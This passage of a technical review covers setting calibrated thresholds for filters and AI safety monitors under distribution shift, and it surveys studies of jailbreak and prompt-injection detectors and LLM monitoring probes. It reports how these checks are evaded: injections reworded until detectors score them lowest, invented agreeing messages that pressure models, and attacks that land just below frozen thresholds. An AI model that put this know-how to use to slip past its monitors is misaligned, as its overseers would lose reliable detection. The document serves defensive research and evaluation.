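| 5% | 10% | 13.2% | 15% |
| 1% | 6% | 5.5% | 3% |
| 0.1% | 5.1% | 2.3% | 0.3% |

A shift in the test distribution weakens the guarantee most, in relative terms, when the target miss rate is low. A total variation distance of 0.05 adds five percentage points to the bound at any target, which multiplies a 10% miss rate by 1.5 and a 0.1% miss rate by 51. A larger calibration sample does not help, because it reduces the uncertainty about P but does not change the distance between P and Q. Only the likelihood-ratio bound grows in proportion to the target, but it requires the strongest assumption, because the ratio is infinite for any message that can appear under Q but had no chance of appearing at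 calibration. The divergence is also infinite in that case, while the total variation distance never exceeds 1.

The bounds can also be loose. In the earlier example, the miss rate rose from 3.8% to 11% when investment scams went from a tenth of attacks to half. For that change, the bound is 19% using Γ = 5, about 35% using the divergence of 0.51, and 43.8% using the total variation distance of 0.4. These bounds allow for a shift entirely towards messages that the filter misses, but the actual shift was towards scams, and the filter still catches 80% of those.

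*Conformal Risk Control*, by Angelopoulos and colleagues, gives a different total variation bound. For a loss of at most B, the expected loss is at most α plus B times the sum of n distances, one between each calibration point and the test point. With 1,000 calibration messages, each at a distance of 0.05, the sum is 50, so the bound is useless for an error rate, which cannot exceed 1. The distances add up because the proof replaces all n calibration points with draws from the test distribution. When the calibration messages are independent draws from a single P, we can replace the test message instead, which adds the distance only once and gives α + B × TV(P, Q). The published bound allows calibration points to have different distributions, but it is informative only if nearly all of them already follow the test distribution.

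### Calibrating for a ball of distributions

An operator who expects a shift can choose a stricter threshold in advance, so that the miss rate stays below α for every Q in a ball of radius ρ around P, meaning every Q within a distance ρ of P. Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Validation*, solve this problem for f-divergences, a family of measures that includes the Kullback-Leibler divergence. They prove that the worst-case quantile over the ball is an ordinary quantile of P at a stricter level, which depends on the divergence, ρ and α, but not on P. The operator solves one equation for the stricter target and then calibrates in the usual way. For total variation, the operator can subtract ρ from the target α, a formula that *When Environments Shift* (2026) gives in a treatment of safe planning.

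The stricter target requires more attack examples. Suppose the miss rate must stay below 1% after the shift, with δ at 5%:

| Assumed limit on the shift | Target to use at calibration | Fewest attack examples |
|---|---|---|
| None needed (Q = P) | 1% | 299 |
| Likelihood ratio at most 3 | 0.33% | 898 |
| Total variation at most 0.005 | 0.5% | 598 |
| KL divergence at most 0.05 | 0.0025% | about 120,000 |
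| Total variation at most 0.05 | none | no sample is large enough |

In the last row the adjusted target is negative, so only a filter that flags every possible attack would qualify.

An f-divergence ball such as the Kullback-Leibler one excludes any distribution that contains messages impossible under P, and new attacks may be exactly that. Aolaritei, Jordan and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction under Lévy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts*, use a ball that includes them. It has two parameters: every example may move by up to ε, and a share ρ of examples may then move anywhere at all. If the score changes by at most k for each unit of change in the input, a movement of ε in the input becomes a movement of at most kε in the score. The calculation can therefore use scores alone. Let F(t) be the share of attacks under P that score t or less, and measure ε on the score scale. The worst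 miss rate at threshold t is then

F(t + ε) + ρ.

The operator calibrates at a target of α − ρ and lowers the resulting threshold by ε. For example, if α = 5%, ρ = 2%, ε = 0.03 and the threshold for a 3% target is 0.40, the filter uses 0.37. Setting ε to zero gives the total variation ball. Setting ρ to zero leaves only a limit on how far each attack's score can fall, which the operator can derive from a bound on how much edits to a single input can change its score. Once ρ reaches α, the guarantee is trivial, as Aolaritei and colleagues point out, because attackers can push the entire permitted share of missed attacks below any threshold.

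Other work limits the average movement of the scores instead. The 1-Wasserstein distance W is the smallest average distance that scores have to move to turn one distribution into the other. *Wasserstein-regularized Conformal Prediction under General Distribution Shift* (2025) uses it to bound the change in the error rate at a given target, provided that the density of the calibration scores is at most L. To raise the miss rate by h with the least movement, attackers would move the scores just above t. Even if the density there is L, this takes an average movement of h²/(2L), so a shift of size W can raise the miss rate by at most √(2LW). If scores run from 0 to 1 and L is 2, an average movement of 0.001 allows an increase of 6.3 percentage points.

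*Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) doesn't require a cap on the density, but it bounds the gap averaged over all targets from 0 to 1, which only loosely limits the gap at any one strict target. An average gap of half a percentage point allows a miss rate of 11% at a target of 1%, because the gap may be confined to targets between 1% and 11%.

### Who supplies the radius

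None of these methods can prove from the calibration sample how far Q will move. Cauchois and colleagues propose a way to choose the radius ρ that they call well motivated but still heuristic. They search the calibration data for regions of input space that hold at least a set share of the examples and have unusually high error, then make ρ large enough for the threshold to meet its target in those regions too. For a message filter, the regions might be attacks in one language or attacks below a certain length. A threshold that meets its target in every subgroup also meets it for any mixture of the subgroups. If attackers move all their traffic into a region that held 10% of calibration attacks, and keep the same proportions within it, the likelihood ratio is 10.

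This procedure offers protection when future data resemble some part of the past data, but it cannot account for a kind of attack that is missing from the calibration sample. If the radius is too small, the guarantee weakens gradually. For example, if a filter has a 1% miss rate under P, the bound on its miss rate is 5.5% at a divergence of 0.05 and about 8% at 0.10.

Even without an attacker, an operator should not assume a tiny radius. Recht and co-authors, cited by Cauchois and colleagues, built new test sets for two standard image benchmarks by following the original procedures, and the error rates of published models rose by 50% to 100%. Cauchois and colleagues also ran a test on nine regression data sets, reweighting the test data along the direction in which the inputs varied most. Prediction intervals that should have contained the true value 95% of the time in many cases contained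 it less often, even when the shift was small.

The experiments by Aolaritei and colleagues also show that coverage depends heavily on the choice of radius. On handwritten digits and photographs, they added random noise to the test images and mislabelled up to 5% of them. Standard conformal prediction fell further below its 90% coverage target as the corruption grew, while their method stayed above it. But they set ρ to the share of labels they had corrupted. For ε they used a small multiple of the noise level that was sufficient in the tests, because the multiple suggested by the theory was too loose. On images from wildlife cameras, where the shift was natural, they computed coverage on labelled test images for a grid of values of ε and ρ. They leave automatic estimation of the two parameters to future work.

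The ball is most useful before the operator has a labelled sample of the new attacks, when the radius must be assumed. With such a sample, the operator could estimate the distance directly, but could also calibrate on the sample and would no longer need the ball. If at most 2% of attack traffic comes from people who adapt to the filter, and the rest stays the same, the total variation distance is at most 0.02. That 2% is an assumption about the attackers' skill and effort, and it may become too low because a successful method can spread among them quickly.

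Narrower assumptions can make robust calibration more efficient. *Not all distributional shifts are equal* (2024) notes that the method of Cauchois and colleagues guards against the worst joint change in inputs and labels. The paper's own procedure is more efficient because it treats a change in the inputs separately from a change in how labels depend on inputs.

### Reweighting the calibration sample

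If the operator knows how the distribution has changed, a worst-case bound is unnecessary. Under covariate shift, the frequency of inputs changes but the probability of each label given the input stays the same. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) corrects for this by weighting each calibration example by w(x) = q(x)/p(x), where p and q are the input densities at calibration and in use, so an input that has become three times as common counts three times as much.

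To bound the miss rate, the operator applies the weights to the attack examples. For a new message x, the method takes the highest t for which

(total weight of calibration attacks scoring below t + w(x)) / (total weight of all calibration attacks + w(x)) ≤ α,

and flags x if it scores t or more. When all the weights are equal, this is the marginal conformal rule. The threshold now depends on the message, because w(x) appears in the formula. Multiplying every weight by the same constant changes nothing, so the operator needs only relative frequencies.

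If 900 of 1,000 calibration attacks are phishing and 100 are investment scams, but the two have since become equally common, each phishing message gets a weight of 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, and each scam gets a weight of 0.5/0.1, or 5. At the old threshold, the filter misses 18 phishing messages with a total weight of 10, and 20 scams with a total weight of 100. The sample's total weight is 1,000, so the weighted miss rate is 11%, which is the true rate under the new mix. The operator can tell from the old sample that they need to lower the threshold t.

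Weighting reduces the information in the sample. Tibshirani and colleagues estimate the effective sample size with a common rule of thumb, which divides the square of the sum of the weights by the sum of the squared weights. In this example, the effective sample size is 360 rather than 1,000.

"Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift" tests its method on 1,503 measurements of the noise made by aircraft wing sections, using prediction intervals meant to contain the true value 90% of the time. Over 5,000 random splits, ordinary conformal intervals contained it for 90.2% of test points without a shift and 82.2% with one. Weighting the calibration data by the true ratio of test to training density raised coverage under the shift to 90.8%. Weights estimated from the data gave 91.0%, but this problem had only five input variables and the artificial shift came from a simple formula.

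This is a marginal guarantee. *PAC Prediction Sets Under Covariate Shift* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2021) uses rejection sampling to get the high-probability form. The method keeps each calibration example with probability w(x)/b, where b is an upper limit on the weights, and discards the rest. The kept examples are independent draws from the new distribution, so the binomial argument applies to them directly. On average, m/b of the m examples remain. In the phishing example b is 5, so the method keeps about 100 phishing messages and all 100 scams. These 200 or so are too few for a 1% target at δ = 5%, which requires 299, even though the original 1,000 were enough.

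Almeida, Bravo and colleagues (2025), in *High Probability Risk Control Under Covariate Shift*, keep the whole sample and weight the losses within Learn then Test. Error rates within one class need an extra step. If the overall share of attacks changes, the weights for all traffic are wrong by a constant factor within each class, even if the label probabilities for each input stay the same. This factor cancels in the weighted conformal rule but not in a test on average losses. To control the false positive rate, Almeida and colleagues therefore include the harmful messages and give each a loss of α before weighting, so that they count neither for nor against the threshold.

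One experiment tested the method on bank-account fraud data, divided into three groups by credit risk so that they differed only by covariate shift. The target was a false positive rate of 5% with 95% confidence, and each group in turn served as the new distribution. Without a correction for the shift, the 95th percentile of the false positive rate in the high-risk group was about twice the target, while the threshold was stricter than necessary in the other two groups. Weighted losses and rejection sampling both met the target in nearly all cases, but the medium-risk group exceeded it by about a quarter of a percentage point. Weighted losses gave a lower average miss rate than rejection sampling, which discards data.

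Both methods require weights, which operators usually have to estimate. To allow for errors in the estimates, Park and colleagues take an interval for each weight and choose a threshold that holds for every combination of weights within the intervals. The problem is easier when attacks fall into a few known families and only their proportions change, because each family then needs only one weight. Angelopoulos and colleagues treat this case as label shift, with labels in place of families, and *PAC Prediction Sets Under Label Shift* (2023) adapts the interval method to it. If the operator knows only that scams now make up between 40% and 60% of attacks, the miss rate at the old threshold lies between 9.2% and 12.8%, and the new threshold has to meet the target miss rate with scams at 60%.

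### Why new attacks defeat the weights

Weighting the calibration examples cannot correct for attacks that were impossible under P. If such an attack occurs under Q, its weight is infinite. Suppose 5% of attacks are now of this kind, and the weights are perfect for the other 95%. If the threshold misses 1% of the familiar attacks and all of the new ones, the miss rate is 5.95%, close to the total variation bound for a distance of 0.05.

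In principle, the weighted rule flags such messages. With a total calibration weight of 1,000 and α at 1%, no threshold satisfies the condition for a message whose weight is above about 10, so the filter stops it regardless of its score. But benign messages can also resemble the new attacks more than they resemble the old ones, and the filter stops those too. The operator would also have to know the weight of a message unlike anything in the calibration sample.

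The usual way to estimate weights is to train a second classifier to distinguish calibration inputs from new ones, which takes only unlabelled examples. That can work for the false positive rate, because nearly all traffic is benign. For the miss rate, the operator needs a representative sample of current attacks, and the attacks that get past the filter are the hardest to collect. When one message in 1,000 is an attack, weights estimated from all traffic mostly reflect changes in benign messages, so they help little with the miss rate. Estimates can be badly wrong even with examples from both periods. In the wing-section experiment, a random forest produced infinite weights in about 2% of cases until the researchers capped its probabilities.

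The assumption about labels can fail too. A message that links to a parcel company's website is benign until someone hijacks the site, after which the same text is an attack. Almeida and colleagues found signs of such a failure in a test on images in six styles, including photographs, paintings and sketches. They calibrated on all the styles together and used each in turn as the new distribution. Weighting often brought the error closer to its 10% limit, but the error stayed within the limit for only two of the six styles.

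*Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) explains that standard covariate shift also requires a test distribution that does not depend on the calibration data. An attacker who sends variants until one passes violates this condition, because the messages then depend on t, and t depends on the calibration sample. The paper describes a weighted method for test distributions that depend on the calibration data, but the weights must account for that dependence, and a filter's operator rarely knows how attackers will respond. The high-probability bounds for a ball of distributions do not require this knowledge. They hold even if the attacker chooses Q after learning t, as long as Q stays within the radius.

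## How have calibrated thresholds held up in tests on real classifiers?

In published tests, calibrated thresholds have mostly met their target error rates when the test data came from the same source as the calibration sample. When the benign traffic came from a different source, false positive rates were often two to five times the target. Miss rates have exceeded 90% on new kinds of attack, but most of those tests calibrated only the false positive rate, so the miss rate had no guaranteed bound.

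### An email filter with a 1% target

*ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of setting a threshold, using 39,935 emails from public collections. The researchers kept 2,000 legitimate emails for calibration and 7,991 emails for testing. Of the test emails, 3,911 were legitimate and the rest were phishing or, more often, ordinary spam. To score the emails, they trained BERT, an older language model, for the task and simply asked two general-purpose models, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o, for the probability that each email was phishing.

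For each model they chose the threshold t in four ways, always with a target false positive rate of 1%. The first picked t on a validation set with 1,705 legitimate emails. The second and third picked t on the same set after rescaling the scores into better probabilities, one with temperature scaling, which has a single parameter, and the other with isotonic regression, which fits a rising step function. The fourth applied the marginal conformal rule to the 2,000 calibration emails. Recall, the share of attacks caught, is one minus the miss rate.

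| Model | Distinct scores | Validation threshold: false positives | Validation threshold: recall | Conformal rule: false positives | Conformal rule: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 1,176 | 0.8% | 99.6% | 0.6% | 99.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 11 | 4.0% | 93.8% | 0.8% | 87.5% |
| GPT-4o | 10 | 1.5% | 88.7% | 0.1% | 56.4% |

Temperature scaling gave the same results as the plain validation threshold for all three models, because it keeps the emails in the same order by score. Isotonic regression changed only BERT's results, raising its false positive rate to 1.3%.

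The conformal rule met the target every time, but Claude's 4.0% under the validation threshold is probably weak evidence about conformal methods. A threshold with a true rate of 4% should flag about 68 of the 1,705 legitimate emails in the validation set, while a 1% target allows 17. Sampling error can't produce a gap that large. A more likely cause is how ties were treated. The 99th percentile of a coarse score often falls on a value that many emails share, and a filter that also flags those emails will exceed the target. A validation threshold that let tied emails pass might have done as well as the conformal one. Bista and colleagues point out that a raw threshold chosen with knowledge of the test labels could reproduce the conformal boundary exactly.

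Small differences in the false positive rate matter when attacks are rare. In a simulated inbox where 2% of emails were phishing, the conformal threshold for BERT reduced false alarms from 83 to 58 per 10,000 emails, a reduction of 25 (95% confidence interval 10 to 43).

### Why scores with few values lose attacks

GPT-4o produced only ten distinct scores, which leaves few thresholds to choose from. Across the targets that Bista and colleagues tried, its conformal thresholds gave false positive rates of 0.1%, 1.5% and 6.7%, with recall of 56.4%, 88.7% and 95.3% respectively. For a 1% target, the filter has to use the threshold with the 0.1% rate, a tenth of what the target allows. Claude had a threshold with a 0.8% rate, so it lost much less recall. Bista and colleagues would reject GPT-4o's scores for this purpose.

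Finer scores can improve recall, but having more distinct values isn't enough. The researchers ran GPT-4o again with some randomness in its answers and averaged three runs, which gave 105 distinct scores and raised recall to 73.2% at a false positive rate of 0.51%. A single randomised run gave 33 distinct scores but a recall of only 28.5%, lower than the ten-value version's, presumably because the randomness also scrambled the ranking of the emails.

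Breaking ties at random raised recall to 80.0% with a false positive rate of 1.1%. But 17.2% of the decisions then depended on the random draw.

### How much error a small sample explains

A threshold's true false positive rate varies by chance. The standard deviation is about 0.2 percentage points with 2,000 calibration examples and a 1% target, and 1.5 points with 200 examples and a 5% target, so larger errors need another explanation.

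Bista and colleagues recalibrated BERT on random subsets of their calibration emails, varying the subset size. The false positive rate averaged 0.6% at every size, but its standard deviation fell from 0.6 percentage points with 100 emails to 0.2 with 1,000. They report a standard deviation of zero for the full 2,000, but only because every subset of that size contains the same emails. A fresh sample of 2,000 would give a different threshold.

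*Detection-Efficient Watermarking for Vision–Language Agents via Risk-Constrained Strength Allocation* (2026) reports a test with a smaller sample, on a detector for watermarks (hidden signals that mark a model's output). Over 20 random splits of the data into 200 and 800 examples, thresholds with a 5% target had an average measured false positive rate of 4.84%, but single splits ranged from 2.38% to 8.62%. The standard deviation was 1.82 points. If 200 benign examples set each threshold, calibration accounts for 1.5 points of the standard deviation, and the limited test set can account for the rest. An operator who saw a rate of 8.62% in the first week might wrongly suspect that the traffic had changed.

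### Too few harmful examples

In *CRC-Screen*, Hasan (2026) studied screening for synthetic DNA orders, where a missed hazard could let a customer build a dangerous protein. The screening score combines three signals: how similar the protein's sequence is to those of known toxins, a hazard rating from five language models that read the protein's public description, and how similar that description is to those of known toxins.

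The sample had 200 toxins and 400 other proteins. In each of ten tests, Hasan held out one taxonomic family of toxins and calibrated on 51 to 58 toxins from the others, using conformal risk control with a target miss rate of 5%. The screener caught all 138 held-out toxins and flagged a harmless protein in only one of the ten tests. But each test was small. With no misses among 29 held-out toxins, the 95% upper confidence bound on a family's true miss rate is 9.8%, and with no misses among five, it is 45%.

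Calibration samples of this size cannot certify a marginal miss rate below about 1.8%, however good the screener is. A target of 0.1% needs 999 toxins. Hasan estimates that the full database of roughly 6,000 toxins would supply about 1,800 for each test. The high-probability guarantee needs more toxins for the same target. With δ at 5%, even a 5% target takes 59 toxins, and none of the ten tests had that many.

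Holding out a family also changes the distribution, so the 5% bound doesn't strictly apply. Hasan adds an estimate of the total variation distance between calibration and test scores, which raises the bound to between 24.3% and 49.4%. The estimate comes from 50-bin histograms, and the smallest test set had only 15 proteins. Histograms that sparse can differ greatly even when the underlying distributions are the same, so part of the apparent shift may be noise. Hasan calls the estimate coarse and says the exact bound could be larger or smaller.

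When the screener used only sequence similarity, toxins from an unfamiliar family scored no higher than harmless proteins. To keep the miss rate within its limit, the method lowered the threshold until the screener flagged everything.

### Benign traffic from another source

Bista and colleagues calibrated BERT on legitimate emails from the Enron company, with a target false positive rate of 1%. When they tested it on 801 legitimate emails from the SpamAssassin collection, it wrongly flagged 17 (2.1%), whereas the target allows eight. Calibrating on SpamAssassin emails had given a rate of 1.1%. The two collections differ in form as well as content, because the Enron emails have no technical headers.

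GPT-4o did worse in the opposite direction, when the threshold was calibrated on SpamAssassin emails and tested on Enron emails. It flagged 1.7% of the 3,110 Enron emails (about 53), compared with 0.1% (about three) when the sources matched. The jump was this large because GPT-4o's scores are coarse, so lowering the threshold by one step can flag many more emails. The next threshold down flagged few enough SpamAssassin emails to pass calibration, so the filter used it. Claude stayed below 1% in both directions.

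In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) found larger errors in detectors for jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a language model's safety training. They calibrated five detectors on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated set of instructions, with a target of 5%, then tested them on 500 prompts that real users had sent to a chatbot. Four detectors use signals from inside the language model, and the fifth measures how improbable the text is. The table gives the range for each detector over four language models. The last two columns show recall, averaged over twelve families of jailbreaks, after recalibration on about 1,000 real-user prompts.

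| Detector | False positives on real-user prompts, curated calibration at 5% | Recall after recalibration at 5% | Recall after recalibration at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 11.6–27.2% | 55–74% | 13–37% |
| Linear probe | 12.4–19.8% | 40–71% | 19–42% |
| GradSafe | 7.8–30.4% | 35–70% | 18–22% |
| HiddenDetect | 2.6–9.8% | 9–53% | 1–27% |
| Windowed perplexity | 12.2–17.4% | 12–25% | 9–17% |

Tehabsim and colleagues calculate that, if the two kinds of prompt were exchangeable, the measured false positive rate would be below about 9% in 95% of cases. It was above that level in 16 of the 20 combinations of detector and language model. They also calibrated MTK on equally small samples of real-user prompts and got lower false positive rates than with the Dolly threshold. The problem was therefore the source of the calibration prompts more than their number.

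For MTK and the linear probe, part of the cause was that training and calibration were not fully separate. Both methods had other Dolly prompts among their benign reference examples. The researchers removed exact duplicates, but Dolly prompts still scored lower than real-user prompts, which lowered the threshold.

Recalibration brought MTK's false positive rate back to between 3.2% and 5.4%, but it also lowered MTK's recall, which had depended on flagging too many inputs. MTK caught 96.5% of jailbreaks aimed at the Llama-2 model with the curated threshold and 57.0% with the corrected one.

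Thresholds calibrated on one collection of real conversations can also fail on another. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) sets each monitor's threshold to flag 1% of 10,000 benign first messages from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. Sampling error at that size is about 0.1 percentage points. On LMSYS-Chat, another such collection, the same thresholds flagged 2.0% to 3.6% of benign messages. Thresholds set to flag 1% of LMSYS messages would flag only 0.2% to 0.5% of WildChat messages. The collections differ in language mix, among other things, with 46% of the WildChat sample in English and 79% of the LMSYS sample.

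Error rates can also vary widely within one subject. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), from the AI company Anthropic, reports tests of filters that block dangerous requests about chemistry and similar fields. The filters wrongly flagged 1.50% of the chemistry questions in a general knowledge test and 26.05% of those in a harder, graduate-level test. A service could have a low overall false positive rate and still block a quarter of research chemists' questions. Larger classifiers generally had lower false positive rates on such questions at the same level of robustness.

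### Paraphrases as a calibration sample

Punjabi (2026), in *Auditing LLM Jailbreak Detectors as Hypothesis Tests*, sets thresholds using paraphrases instead of past traffic. The method gives each prompt its own threshold and assumes that a benign prompt and its paraphrases are exchangeable. Punjabi audited five classifiers, including OpenAI's moderation service and Llama Guard 4, on 150 benign prompts from two collections of requests that look harmful but aren't. At their default thresholds, the classifiers flagged 5–92% of benign paraphrases and detected 36–100% of jailbreaks. After calibration, the false positive rate was 11–23%, and the classifiers detected 10–42% of jailbreaks.

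The abstract reports these rates but not the target α. If the target was 10%, sampling error over 150 prompts could explain a rate of 11% but not one of 23%. All of the rates would meet a target of 25%, but few operators could tolerate a target that high.

After calibration, four of the five classifiers caught only 10% to 14% of jailbreaks, no better than flagging prompts at random at the same false positive rate. This may be because the test compares each prompt with its own paraphrases. A paraphrase of a harmful request is usually still harmful, so a classifier that recognises the meaning gives all the versions similar high scores, and the original doesn't stand out. Llama Guard 4 kept a detection rate of 42%, and two related classifiers showed a similar pattern.

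Exchangeability is also doubtful, because a person wrote the original prompt, and automatic paraphrases tend to be more fluent and more uniform. In Punjabi's results for all five classifiers, the ranks of prompts among their paraphrases clearly departed from the uniform distribution that exchangeability implies. This is some evidence against the assumption but not proof, because tied scores can have the same effect. The assumption would be safer if the operator first paraphrased the incoming prompt and then compared that version with others from the same paraphraser. The audit covers only 150 independent requests, regardless of the number of paraphrases.

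### New attacks against a frozen threshold

Tehabsim and colleagues used published jailbreaks without adapting them to the detectors. After recalibration at 5%, MTK's recall ranged from almost nothing to 100% across jailbreak families. Recall can depend heavily on the exact position of t. On Llama-2, MTK caught 11.4% of one family at a false positive rate of 5.4% and all of it at 7.6%, because nearly all of these attacks scored just below the threshold that gave the 5.4% rate.

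The usual summary of a detector's quality, the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), doesn't show this. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen benign prompt. It was high for that family, at 0.94, but it averages over all false positive rates, including ones that no operator would accept. At a 1% target, none of the four internal detectors caught more than 42% of jailbreaks on average, even though their AUROC reached 0.96.

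Biswas (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, tested three released detectors for prompt injection, an attack that places instructions in text that a language model will read. For each detector, Biswas set the threshold t at the 99th percentile of its scores on 399 benign prompts, for a target false positive rate of 1%, and kept t fixed. The table gives the miss rates.

| Attacks | Number | ProtectAI-v2 | Prompt-Guard-2, larger | Prompt-Guard-2, smaller |
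|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompts, same source as calibration | 263 | 54.8% | 53.2% | 83.7% |
| Jailbreak prompts | 396 | 13.6% | 1.0% | 8.3% |
| Harmful content placed in a document | 60 | 65.0% | 21.7% | 90.0% |
| Harmless-looking instruction placed in a document | 150 | 69.3% | 69.3% | 96.7% |

In the first row, there was no shift and the thresholds met their 1% target, but more than half of the attacks still got past them. In the other rows, the miss rate depends on how closely the attacks resemble those the detectors were built to catch, and jailbreak prompts resemble them most.

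Benign inputs had also changed. ProtectAI-v2 flagged 39.7% of 778 benign documents and 46.0% of 339 benign prompts that contained words typical of injections. The larger Prompt-Guard-2 model flagged 14.5% of the documents and 19.2% of the prompts. With 399 calibration prompts, sampling error is about half a percentage point.

Biswas then tested whether better thresholds would have helped by setting each detector's threshold at the 99th percentile of its scores on benign documents. For attacks in the last row, the miss rates rose to 99.3%, 96.0% and 100%. The old thresholds had caught some of these attacks only because they were low enough to flag many benign documents too. ProtectAI-v2 tended to score the attacks slightly lower than benign documents (AUROC 0.42), so no recalibration could have fixed it.

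A fourth detector, the general-purpose language model Qwen2.5-7B, failed differently. Biswas asked it whether each input contained an injection. It missed 80.5% of the attacks in the last row but flagged only 0.1% of benign documents, so there was room to lower the threshold. Biswas attributes the misses entirely to the frozen threshold, because the AUROC was 0.91. A lower threshold would surely catch more attacks, but the results of Tehabsim and colleagues show that an AUROC of 0.91 doesn't determine how many more it would catch at a 1% false positive rate.

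These attacks were fixed in advance. Biswas also had a language model reword 91 injections several times and keep the version that each detector scored lowest. The miss rate rose from 59.3% to 98.9% for the larger Prompt-Guard-2 model and from 64.8% to 86.8% for ProtectAI-v2. But rewording also reduced the share of injections that worked on a target model from 38.5% to between 15% and 20%. A miss rate that counts every reworded message therefore overstates the harm, though about one injection in six both passed the detector and worked.

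### Pressure from other models

An attacker can sometimes change a score without touching the input that the guarantee covers. In *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, Hu and Su (2026) gave multiple-choice questions to four open-weight language models and used a conformal threshold to select the plausible answers. An error was a set that left out the correct answer. They calibrated the threshold with the models answering alone, at a target error rate of 10%, on random halves of 1,200 question-model pairs, and averaged the results over 2,000 splits.

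Coverage, the share of sets containing the correct answer, was 90.0% when the models answered alone, which met the 10% error target. It fell to 73.9% when the same questions were followed by six invented messages in which other models agreed on a wrong answer. With a 5% error target, coverage fell from 95.0% to 86.4%. Coverage rose slightly when the invented messages disagreed with each other or agreed on the right answer.

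Average coverage understates the harm a selective attacker can do. Hu and Su combined the four models into one system and simulated an attacker who doesn't know the correct answers and applies pressure only to the 10% of questions on which the system is least confident. Coverage on those questions fell from 92.2% to 51.9%, but overall coverage fell only from 90.1% to 86.0%, which an operator could easily mistake for noise.

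Reweighting the calibration sample has no effect here, because the questions are the same as before and every weight equals 1. Separate thresholds for each model left three of the four with coverage between 61% and 74%. Calibrating on examples that include the pressure brought coverage back to 90.0%, but the combined system's sets grew from an average of 2.4 to 3.1 of the four options. If the system acted alone only when one answer remained, it would do so on 3.6% of questions, compared with 44.6% without pressure. Collecting such examples also requires the defender to anticipate the attack.

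The same weakness could affect a message filter whose score depends on surrounding text, such as earlier messages in a conversation or another model's verdict. The operator would need to calibrate on whole contexts, including the parts an attacker can write.

### How laboratories set production thresholds

Laboratories describe only briefly how they choose thresholds for deployed classifiers, and the methods they describe differ from the ones tested above. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's work on detecting requests for help with cyberattacks using probes, which are small classifiers applied to a language model's internal activations. The team chose each threshold on a validation set by minimising a weighted sum of the false positive rate and the miss rate, with most weight on false positives from ordinary traffic.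 This finds a good compromise on the validation data but caps neither rate, and a small change in the weights can change both.

To avoid tuning thresholds on the test distribution, Kramár and colleagues used only short prompts in the validation set and added long documents, conversations with several turns, and jailbreaks to the test sets. This design tests how well a threshold holds up under distribution shift, which random splits of one data set cannot do. Because the validation and test data were not exchangeable, a conformal guarantee from the validation set would not have covered the test results. Their methods improved performance on long inputs but did not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the probe.

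They also tested a cascade with two thresholds, in which the probe passes inputs with low scores, flags those with high scores, and sends the rest to a language model. The cascade sent fewer than 10% of inputs to the language model and still missed fewer attacks than the language model alone. To guarantee the cascade's error rate, the operator would have to calibrate its final decision, because a bound on the probe's errors doesn't cover the language model's.

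*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes Anthropic's newer system, which also uses a probe first and sends an exchange to a larger classifier when the probe's score exceeds a threshold. The complete system refused 0.05% of production traffic. That figure includes correct refusals as well as mistakes, but since nearly all traffic is benign, the false positive rate can't have been much higher. Measuring on production traffic avoids the gap between curated and real prompts. To certify the same rate before release, with δ at 5%, an operator would need at least 5,990 benign examples, which a large service can collect quickly. For attacks, the paper reports how often testers found serious vulnerabilities, which depends on the testers' skill and is not a miss rate on a fixed population.

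Other operators disclose less. *SIRF* (2026) describes a risk classifier that has run for several months on an online platform with "ultra-conservative" cut-offs. The classifier automatically decides clearly risky or clearly safe inputs, and the older system handles uncertain ones. The paper omits the exact thresholds and confidence intervals for compliance reasons. Omitting them may slow attackers, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether the thresholds meet any stated error rate.

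## How can a threshold be made valid for every small perturbation of an input?

An operator can calibrate a threshold for edited attacks without collecting any. The method counts a calibration attack as missed if some permitted edit would bring its score below the threshold. This works in principle for any attack class. The bounds it needs are easiest to compute when the input is a list of numbers, such as the pixels of an image attached to a message, and the attacker can move it only within a ball of radius r, meaning by a distance of at most r.

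### Calibrating on the worst case

Angelopoulos and colleagues give the rule as an extension of conformal risk control. Let Γ be the attack class, and L_i(t; γ) the loss on calibration attack i at threshold t after the change γ. The worst-case loss is

L̃_i(t) = sup over γ in Γ of L_i(t; γ),

where "sup" means the maximum, or the limit that the losses approach if no single change reaches it. The operator takes the least cautious t for which

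[L̃_1(t) + … + L̃_n(t) + B] / (n + 1) ≤ α,

and the expected worst-case loss on a new attack is then at most α. The usual proof still works, because each worst-case loss depends only on its own unedited message. If those messages are exchangeable, so are their worst-case losses. The attacker may know the model and the threshold, since the bound already allows for the best change they could choose.

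The filter flags messages that score t or more, so for the miss rate, the loss is 1 if the edited message scores below t. The worst-case loss is 1 exactly when the message's worst-case score, the lowest the attacker can reach, is below t. With 1,000 calibration attacks and a target of 5%, t is the 50th lowest worst-case score. An operator who wants the high-probability guarantee can apply the order-statistic rule to the same scores. With δ = 5%, t is then the 39th lowest.

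This protection increases false positives, even when nobody is attacking. Suppose benign and attack scores are normally distributed with means of 0 and 4, and both have a standard deviation of 1. A threshold with a 5% miss rate then flags 0.9% of benign messages. If attackers can lower any score by 0.5, the threshold has to drop by 0.5 to keep that miss rate, and it flags 3.2%. If they can lower any score by 1, it flags 8.8%.

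### Why searching for attacks is not enough

Finding the worst-case loss exactly would require checking every permitted change, and there are usually far too many. An attack program that alters each message step by step to lower its score gives only a lower bound on that loss, because the search can stop too early. Suppose it lowers a message's score from 0.80 to 0.45, when a different edit would have reached 0.30. If the threshold t is 0.40, the message counts as caught during calibration, but an attacker with a better program can get it through. A threshold calibrated on the lowest scores the search finds may therefore be too high.

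Calibrating on the results of a search protects against attackers who run the same search program, as long as its edits don't depend on t, because their messages are then exchangeable with the edited calibration messages. Protection against all attackers requires a provable lower bound, s↓(x), on the scores of all permitted edits of x. If s↓(x) is lower than the true minimum, the threshold is stricter than necessary, but the guarantee still holds.

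### Bounding the score at calibration or in use

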